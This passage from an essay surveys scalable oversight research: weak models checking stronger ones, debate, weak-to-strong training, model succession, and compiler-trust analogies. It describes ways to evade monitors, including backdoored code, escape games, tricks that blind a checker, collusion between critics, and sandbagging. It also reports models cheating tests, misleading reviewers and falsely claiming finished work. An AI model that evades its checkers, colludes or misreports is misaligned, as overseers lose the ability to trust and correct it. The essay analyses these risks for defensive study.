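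*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

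The second result is a poor sign for weak checkers, because scoring an argument is much closer to a checker's job than writing software is. A time horizon measures how well a model does a task, so a horizon 270 times as long doesn't mean a strong model is 270 times harder to check.

Critics also dispute how much the horizons show about models' ability to do tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a 50 percent success rate does not measure reliability. The objection is fair when deciding whether to use a model for work, but it is less reassuring when the concern is sabotage, because a model that succeeds half the time may need to succeed only once.

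In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the horizons with data from inside AI companies. Claude Mythos Preview has an 80 percent horizon of about 4 hours on METR's tasks. On real work, Naam finds that models have an 80 percent horizon of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. If he is right, strong models are much less capable at messy work than the chart suggests. But an old checker would presumably do worse on messy work too, and Naam's figures don't show how much worse, so the gap between the two could still be large.

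### Oversight as a game

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured more directly how a checker's success depends on the capability gap. In its experiments, 14 language models played games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.2 3B to a version of GPT-4o, and nearly every model played both roles against the others.

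The researchers scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player with a 200-point lead should win about 76 percent of the time, and one with a 400-point lead about 91 percent. Each model received separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini in every game. The researchers measured a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general ability and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed.

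| Game | What Houdini tries to do | What happens as general ability rises | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers who are trying to identify and vote out the impostor | Both sides improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge to accept an assigned answer | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful change in a working program | Both sides improve, the attackers faster | 10.0% |
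| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a simulated story | Monitors improve, escapers hardly at all | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest score, but it is only slightly better than chance, because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50 percent of the time. In the other games, a Guard who acts at random almost never wins.

To make these estimates, Engels and colleagues also had to assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data. The strongest model's general rating was only 274 points above the weakest's, so no pair in the experiment had a 400-point gap.

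If the Guard were frozen while the Houdinis grew more capable, its success rate would stay about the same in Debate and Wargames, where the Houdinis' skill stayed roughly constant as their general ability rose. The low success rates in those two games come from the Guard's own weakness. In Backdoor Code, a frozen Guard's success rate would fall because the Houdinis get better at the game as their general ability rises.

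Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to a weak model's real job. Houdini alters a program so that it still passes the original tests but gives the wrong output on an input that Houdini chooses. The Guard examines the code five times and takes a majority vote. Even the strongest Houdinis barely exceeded a 50 percent success rate against the weakest Guards. They did better than weaker Houdinis because more of their backdoors worked. A working backdoor from a strong model was no more likely to fool the Guard than one from a weak model.

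In this experiment, the checker was therefore at a disadvantage because it faced more attacks that worked, and there was no sign that the attacks had become subtler. But the backdoors were often obvious to people, and a real attacker could spread one across many files. The results also show only what models from early 2025 did when researchers told them to behave deceptively. A model with its own aims might try harder.

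Some tasks have a limit beyond which greater ability doesn't help. Engels and colleagues tested this with a game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Once models had discovered this strategy, further general ability made no difference. A child who knows the strategy and goes first can beat any computer. Freivalds' client also has a method that no opponent can outplay, but nobody has found such a method for judging research plans.

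### Crossing the gap in several steps

If a strong model is too far ahead of a weak one for the weak one to check it directly, operators could try working up to it in stages. The weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues analysed this idea, assuming that any model that passes its check can become the next trusted checker.

Suppose that one point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles. Let Δ be the gap that the chain has to cross, n the number of equal steps, and a the checker's advantage in rating points when both sides have the same general ability. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

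[1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Δ/n − a)/400))]ⁿ.

For example, with a gap of 800 points and a checker's advantage of 400, the chance of success is about 9 percent with one step and 25 percent with two. It peaks at 33 percent with four steps. With ten, it falls to 23 percent, because each contest is easier to win but more of them must be won.

Splitting a gap into steps helps only in games that favour the checker at equal ability. Without that advantage, extra steps lower the chance of success, which for the same 800-point gap falls from about 1 percent with one step to 0.8 percent with two.

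The calculation treats the steps as independent. The researchers never ran a chain of several steps, and they acknowledge that one step could affect the next in real use. If a scheming model passes its check, it might approve every later schemer, and the remaining steps would then offer no protection.

### Debates before a weaker judge

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two strong models argue in front of a weaker judge, so that each model has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

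Suppose one model gives a false total for a list of a million numbers, and the judge has time to look at only one of them. The judge asks for the totals of the first and second halves, which must add up to the model's answer. At least one of these totals must be wrong, and an opposing model identifies which. The judge then asks the first model to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, the dispute is over a single number, which the judge can look up. Like the random numbers in the sum-check protocol, the opposing model keeps the error from ending up in a claim that nobody checks.

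Experiments with debate have produced mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that debate helped in earlier tests where the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped less when the judge could see it too, which suggests that the debaters had mainly helped by finding evidence.

In their own experiment, a strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting separately as a critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model, from which nothing was hidden, judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which the strong model defended its own answer without a critic.

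The judges' scores are macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect answers equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The table's "solves alone" column gives the strong model's success rate on the tasks, followed by the judge's.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Solves alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
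| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | No significant change |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | No significant change |

The pair with the widest gap in solving ability, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, was among those that benefited. A large gap therefore doesn't rule out useful oversight, at least when the judge can test the critic's claims. In a logic puzzle, for example, the critic can identify a square where the proposed rule gives the wrong colour, and the judge can check it.

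Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Both conditions failed for the last two pairs. When gpt-oss-20B judged without a critic, it did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic present, it started to defer to the stronger model and did its own checking in only 16 to 31 percent.

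Because they had only five pairs, the researchers treat these conditions as a hypothesis. They also found that nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added almost nothing. Operators could therefore get most of the benefit of a debate from one independent critique. A second advocate doesn't substitute for the critic. On the code problems, judges who heard from two consultants did no better than those who heard from one critic, and in one of the two pairs tested, they did significantly worse.

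The weakest judges may do better with a format other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two strong models work through their disagreement step by step. For one pair of strong models, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, the weakest judge did 6.3 percent better with this procedure than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse. The paper suggests that weak judges find it easier to verify a consensus than to decide between two sophisticated arguments.

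However, none of this helps much if the strong models cooperate against the judge. In Elasky's experiment, nobody told the critic to deceive anyone. A scheming model that acts as both proposer and critic could praise its own sabotage, and agreement between two scheming models would be worthless. Operators could use a trusted model as the critic instead, but that critic would probably be no better than the judge at spotting errors, and debate helped only when the critic was better. Cryptographers who design proofs with two provers face a similar problem, and assume that the provers can't communicate during the proof. That separation is hard to enforce on two copies of one model, which could reach the same plan without communicating.

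### Where checking stays easier than doing

Checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it, which is one reason to hope that a weak model can check a stronger one. In Elasky's experiment, the strong models solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems but correctly judged 76 to 91 percent of proposed answers. A model that approved every answer would be right only about as often as the solver, so the higher judging scores reflect an ability to spot mistakes.

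These figures compare each model's checking with its own solving, but a weak trusted model has to check a stronger model's work. Every strong model in the experiment was better at checking than at solving, including those in the two pairs where debate failed.

Sabotage can also reverse the usual situation, in which checking work is easier than doing it. A checker can accept a puzzle answer after confirming one thing, but to approve a program it has to rule out every harmful behaviour an attacker might have hidden, and the attacker needs only one that the checker misses. Checking is reliably easier than doing when a short, exact test covers everything that could go wrong, as with a matrix product or a graph colouring. A program that checks a colouring will work just as well on answers from much stronger models.

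Operators could therefore give the strong model only work that they can check exactly. For example, the model can write a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a small program far less capable than the model can then verify every step. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the operators intended, because the program may otherwise verify a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

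This approach would protect operators where strong models are improving fastest. Newsroom America reports that training by reward has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check solutions, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. The gap between strong models and their checkers should therefore widen fastest in the areas with the best exact checks.

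An automatic check can be inexact. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same setup. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about one task's secret tests, and in another task extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts. A stronger model may thus get better at passing a test without doing the work. This can't happen with Freivalds' test, because a model can pass it reliably only by supplying the right product.

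Automatic tests can also accept honest work that isn't good enough. METR reports that AI agents score substantially lower when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. In the Backdoor Code game, every successful attack passed the program's original tests, because the rules required it to.

Limiting the strong model to work that can be checked exactly would also give up much of its value. An operator could still use it to prove theorems, but not to advise on which research to pursue. Competitors who took that advice might get ahead, so the restriction will be easiest to maintain where mistakes do serious damage and exact specifications already exist.

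### Gradual decline and sudden failure

A frozen checker can become less accurate gradually. Suppose it starts with a 400-point Elo advantage over the strong model, and the strong model gains 200 points a year in the relevant skill. Under the Elo formula, the checker's success rate falls from 91 percent to 76 percent after one year, 50 percent after two and 24 percent after three. Operators who regularly test the checker on current examples of bad work would see the decline and could add human reviewers or stop using the strong model for risky work.

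A checker can also fail all at once. In cryptography, an interactive argument is sound only while the prover lacks the computing power to solve some hard problem. A prover who is close to solving it may gain very little, but one who succeeds may be able to forge as many proofs as she likes. Proofs that are sound even against provers with unlimited computing power can't fail this way.

The equivalent for a weak model would be the strong model finding a trick that always works, such as a style of comment that makes the checker overlook whatever follows it. The checker might still catch 80 percent of ordinary bad work but none of the work that uses the trick. This could happen without the strong model becoming much more capable overall. In Duddu and He's tests, for example, the same Ministral-8B model went from rarely leaking protected details to always leaking them when the questions became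 hostile.

The smooth lines that Engels and colleagues fitted are weak evidence against sudden failure. In Backdoor Code, Houdini could make up to five attempts to produce a working backdoor, but it received no feedback from the Guard, so it could not search for a weakness. A strong model that works with the same checker for months may learn from thousands of verdicts which kinds of work pass.

Operators can hide the checker's verdicts from the strong model, although it may still infer some of them from which of its actions go ahead. They can also update their tests by asking the strong model to write examples of bad work that might fool the checker. But a scheming model has a strong incentive to leave out its most effective examples, just as it has an incentive to deliberately fail a test of its own abilities.

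## Replacing the trusted model with a stronger one

Operators whose checker has fallen behind could examine a newer model, declare it trusted and make it the new checker, then later replace it in the same way. This keeps the capability gap small, but it changes the grounds for trust. In the earlier example, scheming became possible at an ability of 60, so operators who promote a model of 70 to check a model of 80 can't assume the new checker is too weak to scheme. They need evidence that it is loyal, such as audits, a training record or studies of its inner workings.

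*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a research programme built on this kind of succession. People first confirm that Agent 0 isn't scheming. Agent 0 then helps them gather evidence about Agent 1, Agent 1 helps with Agent 2, and people do less of the work at each stage. Every stage ends with an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. If that agent will join the research, people also have to estimate how well they will be able to assess its work, so the handover depends on the agent's competence as well as its loyalty.

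### One honest update or ten sound links

Many people can also contribute to a trusted setup over many years. *Updatable and Universal Common Reference Strings with Applications to zk-SNARKs* (Groth, Kohlweiss and colleagues, 2018) introduces a reference string that anyone can update, even long after the original participants have finished.

Suppose Erin finds the toy string that Alice, Bob and Dave left at 18. She picks the secret 9, raises 18 to that power and gets a remainder of 12. She publishes 12, with a proof that she followed the rules, and deletes her 9. In a group too large to search, the other three could not work out the new trapdoor, 105 × 9, even if they had kept their secrets and pooled them to get the old one, 105. Erin can now rely on proofs made with the new string without trusting anyone who came before her, but her update does not undo forgeries made with the old string.

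Some strings can't be updated this way. Suppose a string contains a hidden version of the sum τ² + τ. An updater with the secret s has to turn it into s²τ² + sτ, so she needs the two terms separately. In many popular proof systems, revealing them would let people forge proofs. Groth and colleagues proved that strings containing such combinations can't be updatable, and built a system whose string contains only separate powers. That string grows with the square of the size of the computation. *Snarky Ceremonies* notes that later updatable systems, including Sonic, Marlin and PLONK, are more efficient, but still less efficient than some systems that can't be updated.

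An updatable string is secure if at least one updater was honest, whereas a succession of models is sound only if every handover was sound. If ten updaters each have an independent 50 percent chance of being honest, there is about a 0.1 percent chance that none of them is. A succession of ten handovers has only about a 60 percent chance of being sound, even if each handover has an independent 95 percent chance.

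| Number of contributors or handovers | At least one contributor is honest (50% each) | Every handover is sound (95% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 59.9% |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 35.8% |

For ten handovers to all be sound 95 percent of the time, each would have to be sound 99.5 percent of the time. The same compounding of failures limited the multi-step oversight that Engels and colleagues analysed.

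The handovers may not be independent, which can improve the odds that they all succeed. If operators use the same test throughout, and it either works on every model or fails on every model, then a 95 percent chance that the test works gives the whole succession a 95 percent chance of success. But if the test doesn't work, operators won't discover this by repeating it ten times.

One bad handover also doesn't guarantee that later ones will fail, since a disloyal model could have a loyal successor. But a disloyal model that helps train or vet its successor has a motive and an opportunity to make the next handover fail too.

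### A fault that copies itself

Programmers have known for decades that a fault can pass unnoticed from one version of a program to the next. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people write and read, into the binary code that a computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates and use the old version to translate the new one. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how this practice can carry a fault from the old compiler into the new one.

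His harmless example is the code \v, which stands for a vertical tab. To add this code to a compiler, a programmer writes the tab's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. She can then replace the 11 in the source with \v, because the new compiler already translates \v to 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but each compiler still inserts it into the next one it compiles.

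Thompson used the same trick to hide an attack:

1. He added code to the compiler's source that recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a password he knew.
2. He added more code that recognised the compiler's own source and put both additions into the new compiler.
3. He compiled the altered source, installed the result as the official compiler and deleted both additions from the source.

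Reading the source would now reveal nothing wrong, but recompiling it would still produce a compiler with both additions. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

A succession of models could preserve a fault in a similar way if each model wrote training data for the next, since some traits can pass from teacher to student through innocent-looking data. A disloyal checker could also preserve a fault by approving only successors that shared its aims. Thompson designed his fault to copy itself, but an accidental fault has no such mechanism unless it gives the model a reason to preserve it.

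### Checking a compiler from outside the succession

In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2010) developed and demonstrated a defence that Henry Spencer had proposed in 1998. Suppose a tester suspects compiler A but trusts a second compiler, T. T can be very slow, and it only has to compile one program, A's source code.

1. The tester compiles A's source with A. The result should be identical to A, which shows that A can reproduce itself.
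2. She compiles A's source with T and gets a new compiler, B. Its binary code will normally differ from A's, because T translates in its own way, but it should do whatever A's source prescribes.
3. She compiles A's source with B and gets C.
4. She compares C with A, bit by bit.

If A matches its source, A and B are two translations of the same program, so they produce the same output from the same input. Given A's source, A produces a copy of itself, so B must also produce a copy of A. If A contains Thompson's additions, C won't contain them, because the tester didn't use A in steps 2 and 3. The comparison then reveals a difference.

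Wheeler tried this on a small C compiler called tcc, with the widely used gcc as the trusted compiler. A match shows only that A contains nothing that isn't in its source, so someone still has to check the source for malicious code.

T can be flawed and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect the result. An old, unrelated compiler is a good choice because its developers could hardly have designed it to target a program that didn't exist yet. An old version of A is a weaker choice because an attacker may have corrupted an ancestor of both versions.

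Wheeler also warns about "pop-up" attacks, in which an attacker adds malicious code to the source of one version and removes it from the next. If programmers use the bad version to compile the next one, the malicious behavior survives in the binary even though the latest source looks clean. He recommends repeating the check for every release.

The advantage of this method is that T can check the hundredth release as directly as the first, so the tester doesn't have to assume that the previous 99 were sound.

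### What neural networks lack

Operators would like to check a strong model the same way, by using a slow trusted model to reproduce it and comparing the copy with the original. But several conditions that make this work for compilers don't hold for AI models.

A neural network has no readable source code. The closest equivalent is its training code and data. Repeating the training and getting identical weights would confirm where the weights came from, but people can't tell how a model will behave by reading its training data.

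Compilers for the same language also have to agree on what each instruction means, while two loyal models can reasonably give different answers to the same question. Suppose an older model, A, wrote some of the strong model's training data, and operators repeat the training with replacement data from a trusted model, T. They would get different weights and somewhat different behaviour even if A was loyal, so a mismatch wouldn't show that anything was wrong.

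Training can also give different results each time, because it uses random numbers and parallel chips may add numbers in a different order. This is the easiest problem to fix, since developers can record the random numbers and control the order, though controlling the order can slow training.

If two models don't match exactly, operators would have to show that the differences are harmless. Wheeler considers this extremely difficult even for compiled programs when an adversary may have tampered with one. The theorem on undetectable backdoors makes it even harder for neural networks.

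### Students that outperform their teachers

Since operators can't compare models exactly, it matters whether faults fade or persist when one model trains the next. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured this for ordinary mistakes. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what the student could achieve. Their main measure was

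share of gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover none of it.

The students almost always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80 percent when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 percent when the gap was small and almost nothing when the supervisor was very weak. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, which is the closest of the three tasks to judging a strong model's work.

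Burns and colleagues also tried a chain of models, in which the smallest labelled data for a larger one, which then labelled data for an even larger one. Adding two intermediate models helped on chess, especially for the largest students. It helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences.

In many cases, the students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often improved early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

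*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier theoretical results in which a student outperforms its supervisor because it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the choice of supervisor shouldn't depend on accuracy alone.

Suppose one supervisor mislabels a random 10 percent of examples, while another is wrong only about the 5 percent that contain a reassuring comment. A student trained by the first supervisor may become nearly 100 percent accurate, because it can't learn a rule that predicts random mistakes. A student trained by the second can easily learn to approve anything with a reassuring comment, which leaves it 95 percent accurate.

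Other studies identify further ways in which students can fail:

- *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds that the method can fail when the data contains misleading patterns. Its remedy is to retrain the student on the examples about which it is most confident.
- *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the supervisor has to perform well on new cases and judge its own confidence accurately, and that too much training on its labels harms the student.
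- *Trust Functions* (2026) points to evidence that confidently wrong labels can ruin a student's training when it faces unfamiliar kinds of data. It treats the problem as one of learning which of the supervisor's labels to trust.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) requires less of the supervisor, which comments on the student's answers but doesn't label them. The student then learns to answer as it would after reading the comments. The supervisor doesn't need to know the right answer, but its comments must not mislead the student, so its honesty still matters.

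These results are more reassuring about an incompetent supervisor than a disloyal one. A disloyal supervisor's errors wouldn't be random, and a student could easily learn a rule such as "approve anything that contains this phrase". The studies also measure whether students give correct answers, and a scheming student could do that throughout training and still keep its aims.

### Models that do alignment research

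Developers have begun to use models to improve the training itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem that Burns had studied to nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. In five days, for about $18,000, they found a method that recovered 97 percent of the gap on a test of chat preferences. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23 percent.

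The student in this experiment was a small model, and the gains did not carry over well. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score improved by half a point, which could have been chance. The agents also found shortcuts. For instance, they noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, so they could score well without doing the task they had been given.

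In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used similar agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, to look for ways to train small models to avoid ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). The best methods reduced all ten, and worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

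The agents' methods beat the best proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers worked on. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

In these experiments, the agents were much more capable than the models they trained. A succession requires a weaker model to train a stronger one, which Chen and colleagues tried in an early study. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's alignment score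 to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

This is encouraging evidence that a model can improve a slightly stronger one. It is much weaker evidence that a model can vouch for a stronger one, because the researchers judged the result with an automated audit called Petri rather than by Sonnet 5's opinion. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the stronger model's score on Petri, so some of the improvement may be specific to that audit. In the small-model experiments, by contrast, Chen and colleagues had reserved Petri as an independent test.

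A disloyal model in Sonnet 5's position could have included examples that taught its successor something the audit didn't measure. A person could read all 2,400 examples in 40 hours, at one a minute. That would be a worthwhile precaution, but she might not recognise a trait hidden in ordinary-looking text.

The experiments on small models also produced some cheating. Chen and colleagues' monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a banned plan. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed each case, but it also ran the agents, so the check could share the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

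### Is a succession better than a frozen checker?

The argument for succession is that keeping the same checker also fails. In the earlier example, a frozen checker's success rate fell from 91 percent to 24 percent in three years. Suppose operators instead replace the checker every year with one that would, if loyal, catch 91 percent of bad work. If each handover is 95 percent likely to be sound, and a disloyal checker catches nothing, the expected success rate is about 78 percent after three handovers (0.95³ × 0.91) and about 54 percent after ten, by which time the frozen checker would be almost useless.

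Small steps may also make each replacement easier to assess, because the new model resembles one that operators already know well. Each time, they can gather new evidence with better tools than they had before. If they find a problem, they can go back to the previous model.

However, operators would notice a frozen checker's decline when it missed planted examples of bad work. A disloyal successor might catch every planted example and approve bad work only when it mattered, so operators might not know that the succession had failed.

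The comparison also depends on the 95 percent figure, which nobody has measured. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people could badly overestimate such figures even if no agent is scheming. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones reviewers don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make or look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could alert the model being tested.

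Bowkis and colleagues cite signs of unreliability in current models. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. Developers can catch such a false claim by running the code, but they have no equally simple way to check a claim that the next model is loyal.

In other sciences, researchers often correct a mistaken consensus through further experiments. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead them to deploy a misaligned model before anyone discovers the error.

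The compiler example suggests that adding a check from outside the succession at each handover would improve the odds. If that check caught half of the disloyal models that the main assessment misses, the chance of a bad handover would fall from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, and the chance that none of ten handovers is bad would rise from 60 percent to about 78 percent. The check could come from another developer's model or from people who haven't seen the predecessor's assessment. It will help less if the checker makes the same mistakes as the predecessor, which is common even between models from different developers. Like Wheeler's test, the check has to take place at every handover, because a disloyal model that goes unchecked at one handover may already have helped train its successor by the next.
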